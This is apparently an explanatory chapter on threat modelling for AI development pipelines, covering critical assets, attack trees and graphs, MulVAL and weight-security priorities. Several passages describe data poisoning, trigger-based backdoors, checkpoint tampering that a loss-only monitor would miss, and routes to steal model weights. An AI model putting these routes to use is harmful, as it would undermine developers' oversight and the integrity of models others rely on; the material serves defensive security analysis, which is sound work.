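# Finding critical assets and attack paths in AI development pipelines

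## The AI development pipeline as a graph

An AI development pipeline is the chain of data stores, code, computers, credentials and people that produces a trained model. An asset is anything in the pipeline worth protecting, such as a dataset, a training cluster, a password or a file of model weights (the learned numbers that encode a trained model's abilities). No developer can guard every asset equally well, so it helps to know which ones an attacker could reach, by what route, and which losses would do the most harm. If the pipeline is drawn as a graph, a diagram of points joined by arrows, a person or a program can search it to answer these questions. An attack path is a sequence of steps through the graph, each made possible by earlier ones, from an attacker's starting position to a goal. A critical asset is one whose compromise would raise a stated risk much more than compromising most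 other assets would.

### From raw data to stored weights

The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence has published almost all of one pipeline. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six language models, 21.6 terabytes of training data, 17 code repositories and 380 checkpoints (snapshots of a model saved during training).

An AI development pipeline begins with data. The K2 Team gathered web text, program code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text, and about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of its training text are synthetic. The resulting data may be kept in more than one store. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection, which developed the Beam model, keeps its finished datasets in Google's cloud storage and copies them to a file system beside the training cluster for production runs. An attacker who could write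 to the local copy could change what the model learns without altering the cloud original.

The code repository holds the programs that filter the data, define the model and run the training. It also holds settings, some of which an attacker could exploit. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025) gives the example of a data mixture that draws 80% of the training text from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. An attacker who changed those shares could amplify a poisoned source without editing any documents. A build server takes the code, adds packages written by outsiders, and assembles the program that the cluster will run. Although the build server stores little of lasting value, its output runs on machines that hold many valuable assets.

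Training runs on a cluster of graphics processors (GPUs). Reflection used 6,144 GPUs to pre-train Beam, and the K2 Team's cluster also serves unrelated workloads. Each training stage starts from the checkpoint that the previous stage produced. In pre-training, the largest K2 model learned to predict the next token over 15.1 trillion tokens. Mid-training continued this on about 1.9 trillion tokens that were chosen more carefully. For post-training, the team made five specialist versions by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a score) and merged them into one model in a job that took only a few minutes. It then used worked demonstrations to close the remaining gaps.

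A checkpoint store holds the snapshots. The K2 cluster writes one about every 250 training steps and deletes most of the older ones. A scheduled job copies completed checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage. The finished weights, 758 gigabytes for the largest K2 model, go to a weight store. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) focuses on the weights because they contain the results of the computing, data and research in a form that a thief can run.

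The weights can be in many places at once. During Beam's reinforcement learning, the trainer kept sending updated weights to the machines that ran the model, without waiting for a durable checkpoint. For every GPU that trained, between 3.9 and 5.4 GPUs did inference (running a model rather than training it). A graph with a single "weight store" leaves out those inference machines, even though any of them that holds a full copy would be as useful to a thief as the store itself.

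Evaluation systems hold the test questions and the scores that determine what happens to a model next. The K2 Team evaluates throughout development and uses the findings to guide later data and training. A forged score can therefore do damage without changing the model itself. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that fraudulent results from an evaluation nobody can reproduce could lead to a malicious model being promoted.

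Credentials (passwords, access keys, login tokens) contain no information about the model, but they determine who can read or write everything else. For instance, the job that copies K2 checkpoints to Amazon needs a credential that permits writing there. Staff hold credentials, approve changes and carry know-how in their heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that an organisation can centralise its weights on secured servers, but its research know-how is scattered across developers' hard drives, documents, conversations and memories. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the most capable states, sorts staff into five sensitivity levels by what they can access and requires two people to authorise critical operations on protected models.

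### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers divide harm to an asset into three kinds, and an attacker targets different parts of the pipeline to cause each kind.

Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read an asset. The obvious breach is a copy of the final weights leaving the organisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had already counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Both can be true if a leak by someone with legitimate access does not count as theft, but the owner loses confidentiality either way.

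Integrity means that an asset is free of unauthorised changes. *AI Integrity* (2026) applies the idea to training data and to weights during both training and use. The Coalition for Secure AI describes an insider who alters a recent checkpoint and then forces the run to restart, so that the cluster loads the altered version and continues from it. The restart might not stand out. During pre-training of the largest K2 model, the run went back by more than one checkpoint interval 40 times, for reasons such as spikes in the training loss (the measure of prediction error), and the K2 Team treats automatic restarts as routine. The program that monitors this run for problems reads only the training loss, so an altered checkpoint that didn't affect the loss would probably not trigger it, though other checks might catch the change.

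Availability means that authorized people and machines can use an asset when they need it. An attacker might delete the checkpoints of a run in progress. The largest K2 model took 450,000 pre-training steps, and without any checkpoints the team would have had to restart from the first step. Hardware faults also threaten availability, which is why the cluster saves checkpoints so often and why copies go to Amazon.

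Protecting one of these properties can weaken another. For example, off-site copies preserve availability, but at a laboratory that keeps its models closed, they also give a thief a second place to steal from. This risk is small for the K2 Team because it publishes its weights. Analysts therefore have to state which harm they are considering before they rank anything. RAND's study of weights covers only theft, copying and mimicry, while Thiergart and colleagues aim to protect all three properties.

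### Nodes, edges, paths and cuts

A directed graph consists of a set of nodes V and a set of edges E, where each edge is an ordered pair (u, v) of nodes. An edge (u, v) allows movement from u to v, but not necessarily from v to u. A path from s to t is a sequence of nodes that starts at s and ends at t, with an edge from each node to the next. A cut between s and t is a set of nodes or edges whose removal leaves no path from s to t.

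The analyst decides what counts as a node. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists 15 assets based on the machine-learning platforms of Uber and Google, from the data lake that stores raw data to the component that monitors a deployed model's performance. An analyst worried about a single stolen key would need a more detailed graph in which the key has its own node.

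The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues has a good example of a deliberate cut. It puts every system with direct access to protected weights inside an isolated zone, called a "weight enclave", and physically limits how much data can flow out. The network links across that boundary would form a cut if they were the only way out, but transfers too large for the limit travel on encrypted physical media, so the cut has to include the media as well. More generally, if a graph is missing an edge, a set of edges that separates attacker from target in the graph may not separate them in the real system.

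The arrows need as much care as the nodes, because people use them for at least three different relations.

An access link runs from one component to another when control of the first helps an attacker gain control of the second. For example, if an engineer's laptop has a saved key to the build server, an access link runs from the laptop to the server.

A data-flow link runs from one component to another when the output of the first becomes an input of the second, so tampering with the first can affect the second. Bitton and colleagues explain why ordinary security tools miss these links. MulVAL, a program that generates attack graphs for computer networks, describes a machine by its installed software, running services, file permissions and network connections. Such a tool treats a training file like any other file. But an attacker who manipulates training data can influence the model's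 decisions, with effects well beyond the machine that stores the file.

A data-flow link does not normally give access. Poisoned text in the data store may change how the model behaves, but it does not give an attacker access to the training cluster. One serious exception is a checkpoint in Python's pickle format. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that a pickle file can run arbitrary code when a program loads it, so the same link can carry both tampered weights and an attacker's commands.

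A dependency is the reliance of a model, dataset or program on another artifact that helped to make it or is needed to run it. Knowing that a dependency exists is not enough to tell what an attacker can do. For example, three of the K2 models took their depth, width and attention-head layout from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, but this design dependency gives Alibaba no control over the K2 cluster. A package that runs during training, however, could give an attacker access. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a non-profit for software security, warns that malicious components in the development environment could gain access to training data or model parameters. The direction of such an attack is easy to get wrong, because a dependency diagram may well have an arrow from the build server to the package it depends on, whereas the attacker moves from the package to the server.

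Most published diagrams of AI development serve other purposes and need adapting for attack analysis. For example, the flow chart in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* runs from algorithms, data, human talent and compute through pre-training, fine-tuning and evaluation to the model weights and their use. It represents production reasonably well, but an analyst would still have to add the laptops, build servers and keys, and work out whether each arrow conveys tampering, access or neither.

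### A small pipeline with invented numbers

Real pipelines have too many parts to analyze by hand, so this example uses a made-up one with eight nodes. The probabilities are invented round numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. The last column gives one way each step might happen.

| From | To | Kind of link | Chance of success | What the step could be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | Engineer's laptop | Access | 0.4 | A deceptive email installs malicious software |
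| Outside attacker | Third-party package | Access | 0.2 | The attacker takes over a maintainer's account |
| Engineer's laptop | Build server | Access | 0.5 | A saved key opens the server |
| Third-party package | Build server | Access | 0.5 | Malicious code runs during a build |
| Build server | Training cluster | Access | 0.6 | The cluster runs a doctored program |
| Training cluster | Weight store | Access | 0.8 | A training job's own key opens the store |
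| Engineer's laptop | Data store | Access | 0.5 | The engineer's account can edit datasets |
| Data store | Trained model | Data flow | 0.4 | Poisoned text survives filtering and changes the model |

Each number is the chance that a step works for an attacker who already controls the component where it starts. The steps are independent, so the success or failure of one does not change the chances of any other. Each step has the same outcome for every path that uses it. If the step from the build server to the cluster fails, it fails whether the attacker came through the laptop or the package. Independence is the least realistic assumption. In a real company, the key that opens the build server might also open the data store, and the two steps would then tend to succeed together.

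The attacker may have either of two goals. A thief wants a copy of the weights and has to reach the weight store. A saboteur wants to tamper with the model, and for that, reaching the training cluster is enough, since whoever controls the cluster can change what the training produces. The saboteur can also go through the data store, provided that the altered data take effect in the trained model. The data-flow link matters only for this kind of tampering: changing what a model learns does not hand anyone a copy of it. (An attacker inside the weight store could overwrite the weights as well, but the only way there leads through the cluster, so this adds no new route.)

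This graph leaves out a lot, including evaluation systems, and its laptop node represents both the engineer and every credential saved on the laptop. Even so, it shows that the attacker's goal changes which nodes are critical. Every path to the weight store passes through the build server, so that node alone is a cut against theft, but not against tampering, because a saboteur can go from the laptop to the data store without touching the build server.

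## What makes an asset critical

An analyst could reasonably call both the weight store and the build server in the small pipeline critical, but in different senses. The weight store holds the model weights a thief is after, while the build server stores nothing a thief would want to keep.

Some assets are valuable in themselves, because stealing or altering them is the harm, while others are valuable for their position, because an attacker who holds them can go on to cause the harm. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) illustrates this with a store of encrypted personal records. The thief wants the records but must also read the key that decrypts them, which has no value of its own. Guarding the records therefore achieves very little if the company neglects the key.

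An asset's positional value comes from what an attacker can reach through it, so it can disappear even if the asset itself doesn't change. If the engineers in the small pipeline removed the training job's key to the weight store, the graph would have no route to the weights. The build server would then no longer matter to a thief, though it would still matter to a saboteur. Graph theory has several ways to measure position, but it can't determine an asset's value in itself, which requires a judgement about harm.

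### Critical for what, and against whom

Whether an asset is critical depends first on which risk the analyst has stated. In the small pipeline, the weight store is what a thief is after, but a saboteur does not need access to it.

Which assets are critical also depends on where the attacker starts. An employee who already has a login to the training cluster doesn't need to go through the laptop or the build server, so securing either one better would not stop that employee. Those same improvements might be the best investment against an outsider.

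How critical an asset is also depends on what the attacker can do with it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare a stolen model with a stolen training method. A thief can run the model straight away, whereas the method only helps someone with the computing power, data and engineers to use it. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen the technique before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards. A small criminal group might therefore want only the model, while a rich rival laboratory might prefer the method. However, a group that can't use a method may be able to sell it to someone who can.

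How critical an asset is also depends on whose losses are counted. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's proposal for a US government security programme, gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden behaviour in a company's model for use in a future war. The company's profits don't change in peacetime. A company that ranks its assets by what it would lose could therefore rank the integrity of its models well below where the public would want it.

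### RAND's argument for the weights

RAND (2024) limited its study to the theft of weights and gave its reasons. They come to five premises:

1. Training a leading model takes enormous inputs. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, rumours of more than 10 terabytes of training data for GPT-4, and a stock of algorithmic improvements on top.
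2. The weights condense all of this. Someone who can't steal them has to gather the same inputs to reproduce them.
3. Someone who does steal them needs only two more things. One is the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The other is the architecture, the layout of the network before training, and the thief may be able to infer that from the weights.
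4. The thief can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring.
5. Developers can guard weights more easily than the alternatives. The files are so large that bulk copying is easier to notice or block, and most people who work with a model can do so through an interface that never shows them the raw numbers. An architecture, by contrast, fits in an engineer's head, and many engineers need to know it. Training data often come from public websites or commercial sellers, so the developer has less exclusive control over them.

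The first four premises are about how much harm a theft would do. The fifth is about where security work is likely to succeed, which is a separate question because an asset can be both critical and very hard to defend. The ease of leaking an architecture may be a reason to spend money on protecting other assets, but it doesn't make the leak less harmful.

The second premise weakens with time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a measurement showing that the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If the trend held and computing prices stayed the same, a model that cost $78 million to train could be matched two years (three halvings) later for about $10 million, provided that the imitator knew the newer methods. So weights are most worth stealing when they are new, and the methods that reduce the cost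 of imitation are worth stealing as well.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2024 study, go further and consider certain algorithmic insights "more strategically valuable than any single model" in some respects, because a laboratory can apply an insight to successive generations of models. But weights remain the better target for anyone who wants a capable model now and cannot train one.

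### Sherman's objection

In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, Sherman (2025) objects to focusing on one component at a time. Policymakers concentrated on training data around 2017 and now concentrate on weights. In Sherman's view, each choice assumes an answer to the open question of which component will drive AI research most, and leaves the other components unprotected. He lists seven components: training data, testing data, models, architectures, weights, and the application programming interfaces and software development kits through which other programs reach a model.

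His strongest evidence is a pair of attacks that ordinary data security does not handle. In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. In a neural backdoor, an attacker tampers with the data or the architecture so that the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in its input. Encryption and access controls can keep a weight file secret, but they can't detect poison in a web page that the developer chose to download. The developer's own training run then damages the model, even though no one has stolen the weights.

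RAND has a good reply to this criticism. Its study describes integrity, availability, training data and source code as important, but openly leaves them outside its scope. Somebody has to decide what to fix first, and a list of seven components doesn't help with that. Sherman also concedes that existing practices, such as access controls, continuous monitoring and strong encryption, could mitigate many of the risks to AI data. If so, some of the neglected components need competent routine security more than they need new attention from policymakers. Sherman's own scope is also narrow, since he sets aside computing hardware and AI agents.

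Sherman could answer that RAND's fifth premise counts against RAND's position when the goal is to prevent tampering rather than theft. The developer's lack of control over public training data makes them less critical to protect from theft, since anyone can collect them, but more critical to protect from tampering, since an attacker can publish data too.

This answer seems right to me only as a point about tampering, and Sherman needs no more than that.

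 RAND's case for weights still stands against a thief who wants to run the model.

### How current schemes set priorities

Security work has since widened in scope. Nevo, who worked on the 2024 study, now wants protection against theft, malicious modification and sabotage. He proposes strict access controls on every system that stores or processes weights or algorithmic insights, and interfaces that stop anyone from acting alone to copy or change weights.

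Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a separate scale for algorithmic insights, with five security levels that correspond to five levels of attacker capability. A laboratory might protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. The researchers let each laboratory decide which insights deserve protection, but they suggest asking how small the idea is, how many people need it, where it exists, and whether outsiders can infer it from the model's behaviour. An insight's value to a thief also depends on how easily it transfers to other models and how long it will stay ahead of what others discover for themselves. They found no strong correlation between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, and give the example of the attention mechanism behind modern language models, which is compact enough to leak in an overheard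 phone call.

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues has the broadest list of critical assets. It covers models above a capability threshold the developer sets, research and software that would help a rival build comparable models, inputs an attacker could poison, and outputs an attacker could use to imitate or reverse-engineer a model. The list is broad because the standard is written for a laboratory close to automating its own AI research. Such a laboratory would earn more from the research its models do internally than from selling access to them, so an attacker would have reason to want much more than one file.

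The standard still puts weights first within that list. Its strictest rules apply inside the weight enclaves, where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run. The signing keys are therefore a possible route into the enclaves and take on some of the importance of the weights. Rules for buildings vary with the threat. A developer worried only about the theft of weights and cryptographic keys follows a different subset from one that also fears sabotage and the theft of algorithms.

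The standard grades jobs as well as equipment. Its five sensitivity levels range from ordinary corporate access to custody of the model weights, and staff undergo new screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. A job's level depends on its access to protected models and to security-critical infrastructure, so an administrator who never opens a weight file can still hold a sensitive post. In a forum comment, luiscosio, who helped with the scheme, says it also labels assets, including training data and evaluation sets, and ties each label to specific controls.

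*Introducing AI Security Priorities* announces an agenda that the security company Irregular wrote with RAND and others in 2026. The agenda ranks areas of work instead of assets, once by importance and once by cost-effectiveness. The most cost-effective areas are shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response. The most important areas tend to need government involvement or difficult research, such as work on confidential computing (hardware that protects data while a program is using them). Keeping two rankings avoids the problem with RAND's fifth premise, because a reader can see when an area is both important and hard to fix.

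### Starting from the asset

An engineer can't use any of these schemes to work out what a particular flaw in a particular pipeline would let an attacker do. The usual method is to take an attack from a catalogue such as ATLAS, which the research organisation MITRE maintains, and ask how somebody could carry it out against the product. The engineer needs to see every part of the pipeline to do this, and has to go through the product again for each new attack.

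Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues start with each vulnerability, ask what it would let an attacker do to an AI asset, and only then look up which attacks have become possible. They distinguish eight types of asset: inputs, outputs, details about outputs (such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters, hyperparameters (settings for the model, the data processing and the training), validation criteria and validation results. For each type, an attacker may gain any of nine capabilities.

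| Capability | What the attacker can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Read the whole asset | Copy a dataset out of storage |
| Partially inspect | Read some of it | Read one folder of a dataset |
| Indirectly inspect | Infer its properties | Work out an architecture from response times |
| Monitor | See whether and how often others use it | Count the requests to a model |
| Make arbitrary changes | Alter any part freely | Change training examples just before use |
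| Make limited changes | Alter a part, or alter it within constraints | Add a pattern too faint for reviewers to see |
| Influence | Affect it through a related asset | Change a model by changing its training data |
| Contribute | Add to it without reading the rest | Feed a poisoned page to a data collector |
| Withhold | Prevent others from using it | Delete a checkpoint |

In their matching step, let F be the attacker's footprint, the set of pairs (x, c) such that some vulnerability gives the attacker capability c over asset x. Let R(A) be the set of pairs that attack A requires. Attack A is possible if, for every (x, c) in R(A), F contains a pair (x, c′) where c′ is either c or a stronger capability that implies it. For example, an attacker who can make arbitrary changes can also make limited ones.

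An attacker's capabilities usually weaken from one asset to the next in the pipeline. An attacker who can rewrite the training data can only influence the model trained on it. An attacker who controls one of two data sources can contribute to the combined dataset but can't read or edit the data from the other source.

The paper's worked example is a backdoor in an image classifier that screens advertisements. An attacker who wants banned images to pass needs two capabilities. The first is contributing to the training data, so that the classifier learns to treat a faint pattern as a sign of a harmless image. The second is making limited changes to the inputs, so that the banned advertisement carries the pattern. An attacker who poisons the data but can't afford the advertising space gains nothing. A search for software flaws would probably overlook the purchase, because ordinary customers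 buy advertisements too.

The same reasoning applies to the small pipeline. An attacker who takes over the engineer's laptop may be able to edit the data store, which more than meets the first requirement. If the finished model is open to the public, anyone can send it a trigger, which meets the second. A specialist in laptop security could record the first fact without knowing about backdoors, and a colleague could match it to the attack's requirements. When someone publishes a new attack, the team adds its requirements to the catalogue and compares them with the footprint it already has.

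The method still needs a list of attacks. The analyst consults it later and with less effort, but can't match an attack that nobody has described. The eight asset types also leave out passwords, build servers and staff, so the analyst needs an ordinary security analysis to find the routes to the AI assets. The analyst can't look for vulnerabilities in outside components, so the method uses written assumptions instead, such as that a large AI company's infrastructure deserves more trust than an anonymous account's. This is better than leaving a blank, but a good reputation is fairly weak evidence that a component is safe from a capable attacker.

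Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also call the dataset "the most critical and sensitive asset" of any machine-learning system, because such systems learn their rules from data. RAND would choose the weights instead. The answer depends on the attacker's goal. The dataset is a strong candidate if the attacker wants to change what a model does, but someone who wants the model itself would still have to train it on the dataset, which is slow and expensive.

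### Four difficult cases

Openly released weights may still need protection from tampering, because an attacker who replaced the official file with an altered one could reach everyone who downloaded it afterwards. RAND sees no further value in securing particular copies of a model once its developer has published it, which is plainly right as far as secrecy goes. But the risk of tampering quite possibly makes the K2 Team's weight store a critical asset, even though a thief would gain nothing from it. Publication helps defenders somewhat, because people who downloaded the original can compare it with the replacement.

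An evaluation server may hold a full copy of secret weights, just as the inference machines do, and an analyst who files it under "testing" in an inventory will probably rate it too low. Nevo lists less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways to bypass a primary security system, and strengthening security on the main store doesn't protect those copies. An analyst who doesn't know about the copy will also overestimate how much that security achieves. The weight enclaves in the standard by Thiergart and colleagues address this by including even machines that only run the model. The server also matters for sabotage, because an altered copy of the weights could produce a false test result.

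A data store can be critical because an attacker could poison it, even if its contents are hardly worth stealing. If it holds text from the open web, a thief could collect much the same text without breaking in. A saboteur may not need to break in either, since publishing a page that the collector picks up can be enough. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate staging area until it passes screening, but they acknowledge that the best available screening is not sufficient against sophisticated attackers. Data is more worth stealing when the developer has put more work into it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count new ways of cleaning and selecting data among the insights worth protecting, and a carefully filtered dataset could reveal some of them.

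The training cluster is both a target and a way to reach other assets. Its computing time is valuable, and in the small pipeline it is a goal for the saboteur and the thief's only way to the weight store. It also holds working copies of the weights during training, so a thief who reaches it may not need the store. An attacker on the cluster can also change training examples as the program reads them, which leaves the stored dataset unchanged, so checking it later would not reveal the tampering.

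Better hardware could prevent an attacker who takes over a computer in the cluster from also taking the model. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that keep weights unreadable even to an attacker who controls the machine around them, but they found that commercial chips fell short of this as of March 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a protected area of the host computer's main processor to isolate their memory, and commercial designs generally don't try to withstand physical attacks.

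## What an attack path is and how a graph encodes it

Each arrow in the small pipeline stands for one step that either works or fails, but many real steps require several conditions to hold at once. An intruder on the engineer's laptop can use the saved key only if the network lets the laptop reach the build server and the server still accepts the key. Analysts record such combinations in attack trees and attack graphs. An attack tree breaks one goal into sub-goals, while an attack graph covers every route that a description of the system allows, to as many goals as the analyst chooses.

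### Attack trees

*Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023) credits Weiss with introducing "threat logic trees" in 1991 and Salter and colleagues with first using the term "attack tree" in 1998. To build an attack tree, an analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top, lists the sub-goals that would achieve it, and breaks each one down the same way until the sub-goals are simple enough to judge directly. At each split, the analyst marks whether the attacker needs all of the sub-goals (AND) or just one (OR).

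The saboteur's goal in the small pipeline, at the top of the tree, is to change what the model learns. Either of two sub-goals achieves this. The first is to control the training cluster through the build server, which the saboteur can attack through the laptop or the third-party package. The second is to poison the data, which is an AND node because the saboteur must be able to edit the data store and the poisoned text must survive filtering. Editing the data store requires control of the laptop, so the laptop appears in the tree twice.

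The laptop appears twice in the tree because each node in a tree can have only one parent. The duplicate adds clutter, and an analyst who treats the two copies as separate machines when estimating the saboteur's chances will count the same deceptive email twice. In a graph, one laptop node can lead to both the build server and the data store.

Attack trees suit a small team studying a single threat at a whiteboard, and they can include bribery or burglary as easily as software flaws. However, a tree contains only the routes the team thought of. Drawing one doesn't require describing the whole system, so the team may never notice a connection it forgot.

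### Attack graphs

The most literal kind of attack graph has a node for every possible situation. *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* (Sommestad and Sandström, 2015) describes a general form in which each node records the state of the whole network and the accounts the attacker controls, and each arrow is an action that changes either. Such a graph can represent an attacker reconfiguring a firewall or getting locked out, but it can be very large. The small pipeline has seven components besides the attacker, and the attacker either controls each one or doesn't, so there are up to 2⁷ = 128 situations. With 50 components, there could be over a quadrillion.

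Most tools therefore give a node to each separate condition, such as "the attacker controls the build server", instead of each combination of conditions. Bitton and colleagues define one widely used form, the logical attack graph, with three sets of nodes:

- Nₚ, the primitive facts, which the analyst or a scanner supplies. "The laptop holds a key to the build server" is one.
- N_d, the derived facts, which follow from other facts. "The attacker controls the build server" is one.
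- Nᵣ, the derivation nodes, each of which is one use of a rule.

The edges satisfy E ⊆ ((Nₚ ∪ N_d) × Nᵣ) ∪ (Nᵣ × N_d). They run from facts to a derivation node, and from a derivation node to the derived fact it establishes. A derivation node is an AND node, which holds only if every fact with an edge into it holds. A derived fact is an OR node, which holds if at least one derivation leading to it holds.

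In the small pipeline, two derivations lead to control of the build server:

| Way in | Everything the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Through the laptop | Control of the laptop; a saved key on it; a network route to the server; a server that still accepts the key |
| Through the package | Control of the package; a build server that downloads the altered version and runs its code |

A defender can close either way in by removing any one item from its row, but has to close both to protect the server.

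In a graph with only OR nodes, an attack path is a single line of arrows. With AND nodes, several branches may have to meet, because the attacker needs one way into each OR node but every way into each AND node. The backdoor in the advertisement classifier, for example, requires the attacker to both poison the training data and buy advertising space. The steps still form a sequence, because the attacker has to do them in some workable order. But a program that searched for any unbroken line of arrows would wrongly report buying an advertisement as an attack in itself.

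### The no-lost-privilege assumption

Most attack-graph tools assume that an attacker who gains a privilege never loses it. Sommestad and Sandström call this the monotonic assumption and explain that tool designers make it to simplify the analysis and let it scale to large networks.

It helps because the set of things the attacker holds can only grow. Let K₀ be the starting facts, and let Kᵢ₊₁ be Kᵢ plus everything the rules can derive from Kᵢ. In the small pipeline, if every step succeeds, K₁ adds the laptop and the package, K₂ the build server and the data store, K₃ the training cluster and the altered model, and K₄ the weight store. The next pass adds nothing, so the program stops. If the rules can derive at most n new facts, at most n passes can add something. The program doesn't need to check whether gaining the cluster made the attacker lose the laptop, or try the same steps in a different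 order.

Real attackers do lose privileges. A defender may notice the intrusion and rebuild the laptop, or an exploit may crash the server it was meant to take over. An attacker who kills a training job to force a restart may lose the job's temporary key. A short-lived key may also expire before the attacker can use it. Suppose an attack needs two keys at once, and the attacker can get the first only during data preparation and the second only during training. If the first expires before training begins, the attack fails, but a program that never removes a privilege will report that it works.

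If every rule depends only on things being present, this assumption can add impossible paths but can't hide real ones, which is the safer kind of error for a security tool. The assumption still distorts decisions, because the analysis gives a laboratory no credit for replacing its keys every hour, and the analyst may recommend spending money to close a route that is already closed.

Rules that depend on something being absent are harder to handle. The survey *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) reports that logical attack graphs cannot support proper reasoning about causes when their rules contain such negation, and mentions an extension by Saha that deals with this. An analyst can sometimes avoid the problem by recording the absence as a fact, such as "this server has no input filter".

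### How MulVAL derives a graph

MulVAL is the attack-graph program that Bitton and colleagues extended to machine learning. Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005) designed it for administrators who had a long list of software flaws and needed to know which ones mattered on their own network. MulVAL uses Datalog, a simple logic language whose programs consist of facts and rules.

The facts come from several sources. A scanner on each machine reports the flawed programs it finds and how the machine is set up. A vulnerability database describes what each flaw lets an attacker do. A firewall-management tool can list which machines may connect to which others. The administrator enters by hand who has accounts on which machines, and writes a policy on who may access which data. Any access the policy doesn't allow counts as a violation.

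MulVAL's main exploit rule has the following preconditions:

- A program on a host contains a flaw.
- An attacker can exploit the flaw remotely to gain the program's privileges.
- The program is running as a network service.
- The attacker can reach that service over the network.

If all of these conditions hold for a malicious user, the attacker can run any code on the host with the program's privileges. The rule has placeholders for the names of the host, program and flaw, so it works for any flaw of this type. When someone reports a new one, the administrator only has to add facts.

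A second rule lets MulVAL model multi-step attacks. Under this rule, an attacker who can run code on one machine can reach whatever the network allows that machine to reach. This access may meet the last precondition of the exploit rule for another host, and the program keeps alternating between the two rules. MulVAL works backwards from a goal, such as reading a protected file, and records which facts and rules led to it, which becomes the attack graph. An administrator can also add a hypothetical flaw to see what would happen if a program had one.

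Ou and colleagues reported that, once the facts were collected, MulVAL took seconds to analyse networks of thousands of machines. Its rules could handle 84% of the Red Hat Linux flaws in the vulnerability definitions the scanner used. On a real network with hundreds of users, it found a policy violation, which the administrators then dealt with. The 2005 version had no rules for flaws that only leak or corrupt data, because the vulnerability database had too little detail about what an attacker could read or change. This gap is serious for AI developers because a flaw that exposed a weight file without giving control of the host would not have appeared in the graph.

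Even with good rules, however, an attack graph can be wrong if the facts it is built from are wrong. Sommestad and Sandström tested MulVAL under fairly realistic conditions. They built networks for eight fictitious organisations, with 199 target machines, and gave MulVAL the results of a commercial vulnerability scanner. Two teams of security specialists then attacked the networks for two days. The teams compromised 29% of the machines that MulVAL had marked as impossible to compromise, more than three times the rate for machines it had marked as possible to compromise.

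The teams were looking for secret keys and may not have tried every machine, which partly explains the low rate among the "possible" machines. The 29% is harder to dismiss. Sommestad and Sandström mainly blame scanner errors and how MulVAL interpreted information about flaws, and they expect similar tools to share the problem. The test is eleven years old and its machines ran deliberately outdated software, so the exact figure may not hold for a modern laboratory. The test still gives good reason to doubt any graph that shows an asset as unreachable.

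### Rules that connect data to a model

Bitton and colleagues added facts and rules to MulVAL so that it can trace an attack into a machine-learning system. One new fact records where the source code of a learning algorithm is stored. Another links a model to its algorithm, its training data and the machines that hold them. Others describe data-transformation jobs and the program that monitors a deployed model and triggers retraining.

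New rules derive what an attacker can do to a model from the access gained in an ordinary break-in. For example, an attacker who can read a model's file gains read access to the model and knowledge of how it works. An attacker who can connect to the prediction service over the network may be able to send inputs to the model. Each type of attack then has its own rule, which includes these capabilities among its preconditions.

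Their poisoning rule covers an attacker who can't see inside the target and uses a stand-in model to prepare harmful training examples. It has ten preconditions:

1. The attacker is hostile.
2. The target model exists, with a known algorithm and training data.
3. The target shares weaknesses with similar models, so what misleads a stand-in is likely to mislead the target too.
4. The attacker knows what task the target performs.
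5. The attacker has data similar enough to the real training data to build the stand-in.
6. Harmful training examples can change the target's behaviour.
7. The attacker has at least limited ability to write to the training data.
8. The attacker has at least limited ability to write to the labels, the correct answers that accompany the examples.
9. The developer keeps retraining the model, so the altered data will eventually take effect.
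10. The attacker can send the finished model at least a few inputs and see its decisions.

If all ten hold, the attacker can make the deployed model give wrong answers to inputs the attacker chooses. The first five let the attacker prepare the examples, the next four let the examples into the model, and the tenth lets the attacker exploit the result.

The seventh precondition connects the break-in to the machine-learning attack. MulVAL can derive it from ordinary facts, such as a flaw in the database that holds the training data. Network scanners cannot establish the third or the sixth, so the analyst has to assert them. For a public chatbot trained mostly on web text, the fourth, fifth and tenth are easy to meet, which leaves write access to the data as the main obstacle. If the developer collects text from the open web, an attacker may be able to contribute some without breaking into anything.

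A conventional graph misses this path because it has no fact that connects the training file to the model. In the small pipeline, it would show the attacker going from the laptop to the data store but no further. Searching for more network routes wouldn't help, since the attacker may never connect to the machine that holds the model.

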